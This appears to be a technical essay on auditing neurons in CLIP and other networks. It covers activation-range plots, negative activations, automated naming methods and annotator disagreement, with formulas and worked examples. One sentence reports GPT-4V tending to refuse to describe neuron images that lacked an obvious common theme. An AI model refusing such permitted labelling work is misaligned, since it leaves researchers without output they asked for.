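Strongly activating images have more effect per image than others. In the last block, the closest match to the CLIP layer that Goh and colleagues studied, the top 100 images have ten times the effect of 100 average ones. But they are so few that the other images account for 98% of the effect. Some popular methods describe a neuron from its top 15 or top 100 images, which leaves nearly all of its effect unexplained.

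The measure uses the absolute size of each change, so it counts an image where the neuron hurts the prediction as much as one where it helps. Part of the effect attributed to weak activations may therefore consist of many small changes in both directions that do little to improve the network's predictions.

Oikarinen and Weng also found neurons that respond to different things at different activation levels. They split each neuron's positive activations into eight bins of equal width and used ImageNet's labels to calculate the share of each class in each bin. They modelled these plots on those of Goh and colleagues, but didn't need to sample images because every image already had a label. Neuron 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, but earlier methods found only the snow. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds across the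 range, though the kind of bird changes with activation strength.

Their proposed remedy describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For an image $x$, the predicted activation is

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains concept $c_i$ and $w_i$ is that concept's weight. The method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would hardly improve the prediction. Because it fits the weights to all of the training images and not just the top ones, a concept that produces only middling activations can still earn a place.

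On new images, the predictions for ResNet-50's last block correlated with the real activations at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The method also did best on four other image networks, two of them vision transformers, but none was CLIP. A harder test replaced ResNet-50's real activations with the predicted ones. The method scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02, on a scale where 1 means that the network behaves as before and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the shortfall arises because many neurons have no simple description.

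Later evidence from language models suggests that the strongest activations matter most. For each token (a word or piece of a word), Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

This need not contradict the ResNet-50 result, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked images for one neuron, whereas Tigges and colleagues ranked neurons for one token. An activation that is low for its neuron can still be among the highest for its image. The shares in the table are also shares of one neuron's effect, which may be small. Weak activations could account for much of that effect while the network as a whole still performs well without them.

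The language-model figure also varies from model to model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models had to keep per token when all were allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, so even the largest Gemma needed nearly three times the share that Tigges and colleagues reported. The number of neurons kept still rose about twentyfold, because larger models have far more neurons. None of these experiments used CLIP, so auditors don't yet have good reason to treat the middle bins as unimportant.

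### A separate description for each range

A weighted sum gives one description for the whole range. Describing each part of the range separately is closer to what an activation-range audit does. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) automated these separate descriptions for ResNet18 and repeated its main comparisons on AlexNet, DenseNet161 and VGG-16. All four are image networks without CLIP's link to text.

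They worked with locations inside images instead of whole images. Their main image set was Ade20K, in which each scene comes with outlines of the objects it contains. For each neuron they gathered all non-zero activations and used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby values, to split them into five clusters from weakest to strongest. More clusters mostly produced the same descriptions again. For each cluster, a search then looked for the best combination of three concept names joined by "or", "and" or "and not". The score was

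$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap S|}{|M\cup S|}$$

where $M$ is the set of locations whose activation lies in the cluster and $S$ is the set of locations that fit the combination of names. It equals 1 when the two sets coincide.

In ResNet18, 93% of the weakest clusters, 37% of the second-weakest and almost none of the other three received vague descriptions such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got such descriptions for every cluster. They concluded that the search returns these descriptions when activations are effectively random, and called such ranges unspecialised.

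The weakest range may still contain something specific. If a concept covers only 0.1% of the locations in a cluster, its score can't exceed 0.001, while the winning descriptions for the weakest clusters averaged 0.27. The search would never choose such a concept, even if most of its occurrences lay in that cluster. The same recall problem therefore arises even though this method has a label for every image and doesn't sample.

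Descriptions often became more specific higher up the activation range. One neuron, for example, responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. Weaker activations also tended to lie around the object that produced the stronger ones. Other neurons responded to different subjects in different clusters, such as one with clusters for windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them to respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations put the figure at 31%.

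Much of that increase could come from examining more ranges. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of containing an unrelated concept, about 84% of neurons would have such a concept in at least one range. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that their judgements were subjective and the figures only indicative. The more secure finding is that about 15% of the neurons had related concepts in every range.

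The exact wording of such descriptions also deserves caution, because two quite different descriptions can fit the same range about equally well. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) built a search that always finds the best-scoring combination of concepts and compared it with the usual shortcut. For the highest activations, with concepts that could overlap in an image, the shortcut missed the best description for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. The descriptions it missed scored only slightly higher than the ones it found, but most of them used different concepts.

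In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an intervention can target one range of a neuron's activations. They studied four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B) using texts already sorted into categories, such as sport or business news. Each neuron's activations for a category formed roughly a bell curve, and for the neurons most active on a category, the curves often overlapped little. They assigned each category the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean. They then compared setting a neuron to zero only when its activation fell in that range with setting it to zero regardless of its activation.

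On encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, both methods nearly eliminated GPT-2's ability to recognise the target category. Accuracy on that category fell by 78 percentage points with the range method and by 81 with the neurons fully off. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 1.5 points with the range method and by 15 with the neurons off. The difference was less useful in Llama, where accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66 points with the range method, compared with 91 with the neurons off. One would expect the range method to do less damage because it leaves more activations untouched. The evidence in its favour is that it still harmed the target category almost as much.

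These ranges are cleaner than an auditor of CLIP should expect. Each text belonged to one of a few known categories, whereas an image from the web can show almost anything, often several things at once. The curves also overlapped heavily in GPT-2's early layers and in neurons that were less active on the category. Haider and colleagues also measured which activations a category produces, as the follow-up searches for the Trump neuron did. In an audit's plot, however, a common subject can obscure a rare one even if the rare one has its own narrow range.

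### Negative activations

For the "mental illness" neuron, the strongest inhibition comes from images of exercise, sports and music events, and many milder negative activations come from pets and travel photos. For the "Ghana" neuron, negative activations come from people of non-African descent and symbols associated with other countries, such as the British flag and the Tesla logo. Many of the images with the most negative activations show weapons, including handguns and military vehicles. Goh and colleagues speculate that the model may have learned this from Ghana's reputation as a peaceful country.

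Interpreting the bars for everyday subjects like pets and travel requires knowing how common those subjects are in the whole probe set, which the plots don't show. If 10% of all images in the probe set were travel photos, a 10% bar for travel in a negative bin would mean that travel has nothing to do with inhibition. The relevant measure is the ratio $\hat p_k/\hat P(c)$, the concept's share in the bin divided by its share overall. The formula above estimates the overall share, and this estimate is fairly reliable for common subjects because they turn up even in a small sample from the near-zero bin.

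DenseNet161 offers some evidence that strong inhibition is as specific as strong excitation. La Rosa and colleagues studied the activations of one of its layers before negative values were set to zero. The vague default descriptions made up 95% of the middle cluster, where activations are close to zero, but only 5% of the most negative cluster and 5% of the most positive one. An audit that started at zero would have missed half of the informative range.

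In some networks, a neuron's negative activations have effects of their own. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" only when its activation is negative. It does this for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

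For this reason, Cammarata now explains the positive and negative sides of a neuron, called poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, also a language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. On this view, some neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts had one job on each side of zero.

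In Cammarata's experience, including weaker activations mostly adds related concepts. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This differs sharply from the finding that 85% of neurons in ResNet18 have unrelated concepts. The two findings come from different kinds of network, and both depend on someone's judgement of what counts as related.

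Separating the positive and negative poles would help less with the CLIP neurons in the audits, where only the positive pole affects later layers. For the "Ghana" neuron, the split would separate the weapons that inhibit it from everything that excites it. Its responses to flags and to ethnicity would still both be in the positive pole, so an auditor would need several bins there to tell them apart.

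## How the list of concept names limits the findings

With enough bins, an auditor can separate the flags that excite the "Ghana" neuron most from the faces that excite it less. But the plot will show the difference only if the annotator has a name for each kind of image. An annotator can invent the names after seeing the images, a program can choose them from a fixed list, or a language model can write them.

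### Categories invented after seeing the images

In the audits by Goh and colleagues, the annotator chose categories in this way, "informed by the hypothesis" the team had about the neuron. This lets an audit pick up subjects that nobody would have put on a list, such as the Tesla logo among the images that inhibit the "Ghana" neuron. But the hypothesis also influences which images the annotator groups together.

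The words that most excite the "mental illness" neuron include feelings ("lonely", "stressed"), terms related to treatment ("psychology", "therapy") and insults ("insane", "psycho"). If an auditor put them all into one category for negative mental states, the category's bar would be the same height whether the top bin held advertisements for therapy or the word "psycho". To find out whether CLIP associates mental illness with insults, the auditor needs a separate category for insults.

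The team contrasted unpleasant mental states with pleasant scenes, such as pets, but other contrasts may also fit these images. An annotator who suspected that the neuron distinguishes writing from photographs could have used those two categories instead and labeled the pet images only as "photographs".

The audit of the Trump neuron grouped four images about black and gay rights into one category. This made the category easier to notice, since one or two images of each subject might have looked like outliers. But only the later searches, one for each term, could show that both subjects inhibit the neuron.

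Annotators also leave out what they don't recognise. The main CLIP model has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues suspected that these neurons differed in interesting ways, but wrote that they "lacked the cultural knowledge" to appreciate the differences. They had to look up the word "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama, when it appeared in an image they generated to excite the South African neuron. An annotator who didn't look it up would probably have filed such images under "text" or "other".

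A neuron can also respond to a feature that doesn't match any obvious category. One CLIP neuron responds to words ending in "-ing", whatever they mean, so its images would look like a random mixture if you sorted them by subject.

Choosing categories and counting them in the same images can also overstate how common a category is. Suppose 50 subjects each make up 2% of the images in a bin. In a sample of 20, there is about a 30% chance that at least one subject appears three or more times. The annotator would notice that subject and give it a category, and the plot would show it at 15% or higher instead of 2%. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the categories from one half of the images and counting them in the other half.

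### How CLIP-Dissect chooses from a fixed list

A fixed list of concept names removes the temptation to fit categories to the sample and lets a program label thousands of neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced a widely used program of this kind, which uses CLIP to name neurons in other image networks. The user supplies the network, a set of unlabeled probe images, and a list of names, which by default is the 20,000 most common English words.

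1. CLIP turns every image and every name into a vector. The product $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$ measures how well image $i$ matches name $j$. For 50,000 images and 20,000 names, this makes a matrix of a billion entries.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study and records the neuron's average activation on each. These numbers form the neuron's activation vector $q_k$.
3. The program scores every name by how well its column in the matrix fits the activation vector, and the neuron gets the name with the highest score:

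$$\text{label}_k=\arg\max_m\ \text{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)$$

Much depends on the scoring rule. The one that worked best first turns the matches for each image into probabilities that add up to 1 over the whole list:

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{im}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}}$$

Here $a$ is a constant, set to 10. The score of a name is then

$$\sum_i\log\bigl[1+r_i\,(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1)\bigr]-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

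where $r_i$ is the assumed chance that image $i$ is a true example of what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all others. The second term, whose strength $\lambda$ sets, penalises names that would fit the top images of many neurons.

The label therefore depends only on the neuron's top 100 images. Oikarinen and Weng also tried a plain cosine similarity that uses all the images. When the list included the right name, this method chose it for an average of 10% of neurons across four probe sets, compared with 77% for the rule above. They think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. But the rule above cannot find a second subject in the middle of a neuron's activation range, such as ethnicity for the "Ghana" neuron.

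### When the right name is missing

The program always returns a name, because one score is always the highest. A substitute can even get a higher probability than the right name would have got. Suppose a list has only four names, and CLIP's match scores for a picture of a lighthouse are 0.30 for "lighthouse", 0.25 for "tower", 0.24 for "harbour" and 0.15 for "tortoise". The formula then gives "lighthouse" a probability of 42% and "tower" about 25%. If "lighthouse" were missing from the list, "tower" would get 44%.

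Oikarinen and Weng measured how the list of concept names affects the names chosen for the output neurons of a ResNet-50. Training assigns each of these neurons one ImageNet class, so the right name is known. The study kept the images the same and changed the list. A language model rated how close in meaning each chosen name was to the right one, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Names on the list | Average closeness to the right name |
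|---|---|
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| Concept names from Broden | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

With the last list, the program gave 95% of the neurons exactly the right name. Having the right thousand names helped far more than adding 17,000 common words. But nobody knows the right name for a hidden neuron in CLIP in advance, so an auditor can't tell which of these rows the audit resembles.

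The paper tested missing concepts by leaving out images rather than names. Its probe set was CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that contains no dogs or birds. The program still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons, but it gave a wrong name to the rest, more than 60% of the total. It recognised a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the neuron and CLIP responded to the same faint resemblances in them. So a good list of names can partly make up for missing images, but no set of images can make the program return a name that isn't on its list.

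In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) test a method that lets an auditor add missing concept names. The earlier search by La Rosa and colleagues for combinations of three names needed people to outline every object in the probe images. The new version instead uses a segmentation model, which marks where in an image each thing the user names appears.

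One neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. The Ade20K collection has no label for these, so the search returned "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an overlap of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing names, the search returned those instead and the overlap rose. The first label was wrong but plausible, because shop windows often have brand names on or near them. The auditors found the problem only by comparing the label with where the neuron was active in the images.

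An irrelevant extra name usually does little harm in this method, because the search uses it only if it improves the overlap. But names that an auditor adds after studying certain images tend to fit those images, so the auditor has to test the new label on different images to check that it is really better.

A high score doesn't prove that a label is sensible. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a network trained to tell bird species apart. When they applied an earlier method with Ade20K's images and names, one neuron was labeled "pool table" with an overlap of 0.328, more than three times the score of the brand-name label. The network had never learned about pool tables. The neuron responded to something in those pictures, and "pool table" was the best match among Ade20K's names.

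One remedy is to let the program leave a neuron unnamed. Oikarinen and Weng set a minimum score for CLIP-Dissect. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave names above this minimum an average of 0.75 and names below it 0.53. About 78% of neurons in a ResNet-50 and 70% in a ResNet-18 reached the minimum. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) used a similar cut-off for several vision transformers, including a CLIP model in which an average of 309 neurons per layer passed. But a low score can mean either that the neuron has no simple subject or that the list lacks its name.

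*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to a model trained on an infant's experience and found both useful and spurious labels. Some neurons responded to things the model had never learned a word for, and the longer list of concept names supplied one. Others got labels that didn't fit the images that activated them most.

### What adding names can and cannot repair

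Adding a name to the list helps when the probe set contains the concept, the annotator or program can recognise it, and the list lacks only the word for it. The shop windows met all three conditions. Even the theoretical guarantees for such methods apply only when the right concept is on the list.

Some failures have causes other than the list of names. In the first layer of a large ImageNet network, Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that probably detects stripes, but the program called it "zebra". The word "stripes" was on the list, and the program had used it correctly for a neuron in another network. It chose "zebra" here because CLIP compares names with whole pictures, and many pictures with strong stripes show zebras. In the same layer, the program called a neuron for blue "underwater", and human annotators made the same mistake. The program failed completely on a neuron that responds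 to white backgrounds.

Other concepts have no convenient name. La Rosa and Gilpin found neurons whose images shared a visual pattern that no name on their list described. They think naming these patterns will require better segmentation models, because today's models outline objects much better than patterns. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a language model to propose names and an image generator to test them. They point out that both models must understand the concept. This is a problem for medical and satellite images.

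A longer list also makes it more likely that a wrong name will score highest by chance. If each irrelevant name had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one, a list of 3,000 would contain at least one such name about 26% of the time, and a list of 20,000 about 86% of the time. In the ResNet-50 test, the benefit of more words clearly outweighed this risk, but it may not if the list already covers the subject well and the auditor adds thousands of near-synonyms.

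### Using CLIP to name concepts inside CLIP

CLIP-Dissect is convenient for auditing CLIP, but then the same model both produces the activations and scores how well each image matches each concept name. If CLIP confuses tortoises with lighthouses, pictures of tortoises will score high for "lighthouse" in the matrix. A neuron that responds to both tortoises and lighthouses would then appear to respond only to lighthouses, and the audit would miss the confusion.

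This happens in practice when images contain writing. Goh and colleagues placed the word "pizza" eight times over a picture of a chihuahua, and a classifier built on CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. A person would report a dog and some writing. An audit that used CLIP as the annotator could not reliably distinguish a neuron for pizza from a neuron for the word "pizza".

CLIP's output can also omit objects that one of its neurons still detects. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke down CLIP's image vectors into short weighted lists of concept names. "Dog" was among the names with high weights when the dog was in the centre of the picture, but not when it was at the edge. The neurons that Goh and colleagues audited come just before the step that combines all locations into one vector. One of them might respond to a small lighthouse on the horizon, while the final vector, and so the label,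 includes only the sea.

*ConceptScope* (2025) used CLIP to sort the visual concepts in image collections into types, such as those that define a class and those that form its context. It then repeated the sorting with three CLIP models trained on different data. The average agreement between pairs of models was 0.875 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of training data evidently made little difference for that task. But all three models learned by matching web images to captions, so they could agree and still share blind spots. A person or a model trained in a different way is a safer check for an audit of CLIP.

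### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can write free-form descriptions of images, so the auditor doesn't have to supply a list of concept names. Hoang and colleagues compared two such methods on a CLIP ResNet-50, using their million LAION images. They labelled the first 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before CLIP combines information from different image locations.

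The older method, MILAN, learned to describe neurons from captions people had written for the top images of other networks' neurons. It labelled 168 of the 512 neurons "text". The newer method gave 36 top images of each neuron to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked what they had in common. For many of the 168 neurons, GPT-4V named the specific word that activated the neuron, and for others the subject of the writing, such as video games. Across all 512 neurons, MILAN used "text" more than 175 times and GPT-4V about 50 times.

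"Text" is a poor label because many images in LAION contain writing, so it fits much of the rest of the probe set as well as the neuron's top images. An auditor who saw only MILAN's labels could conclude that a third of the neurons in this sample respond to roughly the same thing, even though one may respond to a brand name and another to a greeting.

GPT-4V's descriptions also have limits. Hoang and colleagues first took a neuron's 100 most activating images and kept the 36 most similar to one another, as measured by another CLIP model. This makes a clear answer more likely, but if the neuron responds to several subjects, it may remove the images of all but one. When the images had no obvious common theme, GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer. It also sometimes gave answers too vague to use, such as that the image showed a variety of objects. The prompt included examples of bad answers to discourage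 this.

Tests on neurons whose correct labels are known show that a description can be reasonable and still not match the correct label. GPT-4V described an ImageNet network's output neuron for the tench, a freshwater fish, as "people holding fish". Anglers like to pose with their catch, so this probably described the images fairly. GPT-4V also gave the same label, "sharks", to separate neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads.

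Asking more language models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) studied attention heads in CLIP, the parts of its vision transformers that combine information from different places in the image. Another method had supplied five short text descriptions for each head. ChatGPT summed them up in one concept, and three other language models judged how many of the five fitted it. Their agreement shows that the concept summarizes the descriptions well, but they could still have agreed if the descriptions had missed what the head responds to.

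### What drives a neuron and what accompanies it

As in the tench example, if a neuron's top images all contain the same two things, they can't show which of the two excites it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding images that look similar but leave the neuron mostly inactive. For each top image, the program finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, on which the neuron's activation is below its average. A model that accepts images is then given both sets and asked to name what appears in the top images but not in the added ones.

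In one example, a neuron responds to cartons, but its top images often show cats sitting in cartons. A model given only those images might well label the neuron "cat". The contrasting set contains cats without cartons, which makes "carton" the better label.

They tested this on a CLIP vision transformer, using units from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses the transformer's activations as a larger number of units, few of which are active at once. The language model wrote 600 labels for 200 units, of which 390 were distinct when it was given only the activating images and 529 when it was also given contrasting images. The labels written with contrasting images also predicted the units' activations better for all but one of the language models they tried, by more than 18% in the best case.

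Comparing a unit's top images with similar images that do not activate it can also reveal subjects that an auditor of CLIP particularly wants to find. One unit's top images mostly showed Asian men in business clothes. With this comparison, the labels focused more on the men's Asian origin, whereas an auditor who saw only the top images could easily have called it a unit for business clothes.

The second part of the method uses the contrasts to choose among existing names. If $\phi(x^+)$ is the CLIP vector of an activating image and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its counterpart, both with length 1, the program computes

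$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\bigl(\phi(x^+)\cdot\phi(x^-)\bigr)\,\phi(x^-)$$

With $\gamma=1$, this removes the part of the first vector that points in the direction of the second. The program adds up the results for all pairs, weighting stronger activations more heavily, and picks the name whose vector best fits the sum. For one unit, older methods gave "spider" or "garden spider". The new method gave "spider web", using contrasting pictures of spiders and insects without webs. Generated pictures of spider webs activated the unit strongly, but pictures of spiders didn't. One of the unit's top five images also showed a web with no spider.

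Subtracting too much can make the program choose the wrong name. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrasts were other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed so much of what animals have in common that the program chose "elephant tree", a plant. With half subtraction ($\gamma=0.5$), it returned to "African elephant". In another test, on pictures of skin, the two sets had an average similarity of 0.96, and full subtraction again did worse than half.

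In the same experiments, Bouanani and colleagues measured how much new names help. They started with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and added names written by a model. They then generated pictures of each chosen label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the neuron. Averaged over several labelling methods, activation rose by 8% with names written from activating images alone and by 10% with names written from contrasts. New names helped more on the skin images, where the original list had only eight diagnoses and so left more room for improvement. There, names from contrasts raised a different score, the correlation between label and activation, by 35%.

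The method is good at finding what activates a neuron most, but it is weaker for an activation-range audit. Weighted sums of concepts fitted to the whole range predicted activations on ordinary images better, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.26. The method also relies on CLIP to find the contrasting pictures, so it inherits CLIP's blind spots.

A human annotator can also use contrasts, by looking at pairs of similar images with very different activations when choosing the categories. These pairs show the annotator which images activated the neuron strongly, so they should come from a separate set, and the annotator should then sort the audit's images without seeing their activations.

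### Broad names and narrow names

Even a correct name can be too broad or too narrow. "Animal", "dog" and "Border collie" can all describe the same picture. A broad name covers enough images for a reliable estimate but hides differences within the group, which a narrower name can show if enough images match it.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used three methods to name the same 64 neurons from a network, unrelated to CLIP, that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. The first method used people's lists of the objects in each image to search a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for those that fitted the activating images and not the inactive ones. The second was CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 common words. In the third, GPT-4 named each neuron from the lists of objects. The team then searched Google Images for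 each name and checked how many of the pictures activated the neuron.

| Neuron | Wikipedia hierarchy | 20,000 common words | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cross walk": 89% (29%) | "restaurants": 32% (34%) | "street scene": 92% (30%) |
| 50 | "night table": 66% (63%) | "bedroom": 100% (63%) | "living room": 94% (63%) |
| 56 | "flusher, soap dish": 90% (64%) | "bedroom": 2% (46%) | "toilet brush": 95% (35%) |

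The first figure is the share of pictures that activated the neuron, among those found under the name. The figure in brackets is the same share for pictures found under that method's other names.

Neuron 1 responds about equally well to "cross walk" and "street scene". These searches can't show whether it detects crossings in particular or streets in general. To find out, the team would have needed pictures of streets without crossings. Neuron 50 passes the test for both "bedroom" and "living room", so either name alone would make it seem narrower than it is.

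Dalal and colleagues treated a name as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. GPT-4 produced confirmed names for 27 neurons, the hierarchy for 20 and the word list for 8. But GPT-4's 27 neurons shared only 14 different names, including both "kitchen" and "kitchen scene", while the hierarchy's 20 neurons had 19. The broader vocabulary therefore explained more neurons while distinguishing fewer of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the word list, because CLIP-Dissect didn't use people's lists of objects.

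People who judge labels may also favour broad names. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate labels for the bird network on a scale from 1 to 5. Labels from a method with a fixed list of everyday objects, such as "bird" and "animal", scored 3.8 for matching the images, while La Rosa and Gilpin's more detailed labels scored 3.3. But the detailed labels scored higher for relevance to the network's task of telling species apart, at 4.3 compared with 2.6. Participants without expert knowledge had little reason to rate "bird" as wrong, but that label doesn't help explain how the network distinguishes one bird from another.

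Automatic scores also often fail to detect concept names that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated overly broad names by adding a correct concept's label to extra images chosen at random, and overly narrow names by removing labels at random. A useful score should drop in both cases, but most scores they examined failed at least one test.

In an audit with few labels per bin, narrow names each get too few images for a precise estimate. Suppose 12 of the 20 images sampled from a bin show dogs, so the estimate for "dog" is 60%. If the annotator divides the dogs evenly among six breeds, each breed gets two images, or 10%, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 30%. Six short bars on a chart could easily look like noise, although most of the bin shows dogs. A breed that makes up 5% of the bin would be missing from a sample of this size 36% of the time.

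Concept names at different levels of detail can also reveal different properties of one neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin found that, for the same activations of a neuron in the bird network, names of species and colours gave one explanation and names of body parts gave another. Combining all the names gave the highest overlap, but the combined explanation had room for only three names, so it left out some of those in the other two explanations.

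An auditor can record the narrow name for each image and combine the groups later, since "Border collie" and "pug" are easy to merge into "dog", but splitting "dog" requires looking at the images again. It is best to plot both levels, because CLIP's groups don't always match ours. Goh and colleagues found that the Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, while the general United States neuron mostly doesn't respond to places that have a more specific neuron, such as the West Coast. If an auditor merged pictures of Los Angeles into "United States", the general neuron would seem to miss many American images, when it actually responds to a narrower group that has no common English name.

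## Why annotators disagree about bin labels

Once the categories exist, someone has to assign each image to one. Nick Cammarata did this for the CLIP plots, as he had earlier for the 2020 study of a curve-detecting neuron.

### Relying on one labeller

The curve neuron prefers curves that bend in one particular direction. Cammarata sorted more than 800 small image crops into four groups without seeing the activations. A "curve" had to run across most of the crop in roughly the neuron's preferred orientation. An "imperfect curve" had a clear defect, such as being too flat or slightly off in orientation. An "opposing curve" was off by more than 45 degrees, and a crop without a curve was "unrelated". These definitions are unusually precise, but they don't clearly cover a curve that is 30 degrees off, which is hardly "slightly" off but isn't opposing either. Two careful people could label it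 differently.

After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and found it hard to tell whether a subtle curve was in the picture or an illusion. Many crops that excited the neuron had ended up outside the two curve groups. The team drew the previous-layer features that had excited the neuron in these crops, and many of the drawings revealed faint curves missed during labelling.

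That is good evidence about those crops, but it reveals mistakes in only one direction. A crop that contained a faint curve but did not activate the neuron would stay in the "unrelated" group. If an auditor corrected only the labels of images that activated the neuron, the neuron's precision and recall would both rise, even if the original labels were equally poor across all images.

Hiding the activations from labellers doesn't help much when they can guess them from the image. Anyone who has seen the Trump neuron's top images can guess that a "Make America Great Again" hat activated it strongly. A labeller's standards can also drift between the first image and the six-hundredth, even when the activations are hidden. Shuffling the images from all bins together doesn't prevent this drift, but it spreads the effect evenly across the bins.

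The CLIP audits have only one label per image, so we can't calculate how often two annotators would have agreed or how much the bars would have changed with a different annotator. An auditor working alone can include some images twice and check whether the labels match. But this measures only consistency, because someone who misses a small lighthouse once will probably miss it again.

A second labeller from the same team might not have helped with the three Africa neurons, because the team didn't know enough about the cultures to see how the neurons differ beyond country names and flags. Two labellers who can't tell Kenyan from Ghanaian clothing would agree on the label "African clothing".

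### How often paid raters disagree

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured annotator disagreement on a large scale in *Beyond Top Activations*. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to select the images that contain a given concept. The neurons they studied came from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, so the results don't directly measure how people label images for CLIP.

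The team first ran a test with ten ResNet-50 neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. It chose ImageNet classes that seemed fairly unambiguous and used ImageNet's labels as the right answers. The team estimated that raters were wrong about 23% of the time.

The main study covered 100 neurons from each network. Five automatic methods each proposed an explanation for every neuron, and three raters judged each of 180 images per explanation, for a total of 540,000 ratings.

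To measure agreement, the team used Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of rater pairs that give an image the same label, averaged over all images. $\bar P_e$ is the share expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Raters | What they labelled | Kappa |
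|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Clear concepts in the test | 0.395 |
| Paid raters | Proposed explanations, ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Paid raters | Proposed explanations, vision transformer | 0.191 |
| Three of the researchers | The test concepts, 150 images per neuron | 0.774 |

Kappa also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose every rating has an independent 23% chance of being wrong. If half of the images show the concept, kappa is 0.29. If only 5% show it, kappa drops to 0.07 for the same raters, because they agree mostly when both say no, which would often happen by chance. An auditor who calculates kappa separately for each bin should therefore expect lower values near zero activation, where most concepts are rare, even if the raters are just as careful there.

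Errors at this rate would flatten an activation-range plot. If a share $p$ of a bin's images really show the concept and raters err at rate $\eta$ in both directions, the expected height of the bar is

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

In the invented lighthouse audit, the bars were 0%, 0%, 20%, 60% and 90%. If these are the true shares, a typical paid rater with a 23% error rate would produce bars of about 23%, 23%, 34%, 55% and 72%, and the neuron would seem to respond to lighthouses at every level of activation. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct the bars by reversing the formula, but this nearly doubles the random error from labelling only a few images.

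Labeling errors do the most damage when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a lighthouse. A rater with a 23% error rate would mark about 8 of the 10, along with about 2,300 images without a lighthouse. Only about one in 300 of the marked images would show a lighthouse. A dedicated researcher probably makes far fewer mistakes, but even a 1% error rate would lead to about 100 images being wrongly marked.

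### Which disagreements more raters can settle

Some of these mistakes come from carelessness. The paid raters got five cents for a task with 15 images and spent about one second on each. If their slips are independent, other raters can outvote them. With a 23% error rate, the majority of three raters is wrong 13% of the time, and the majority of nine only 3.5% of the time. That cuts the number of false lighthouses from 2,300 to about 1,340 with three raters and about 350 with nine, which is still far more than the ten real ones.

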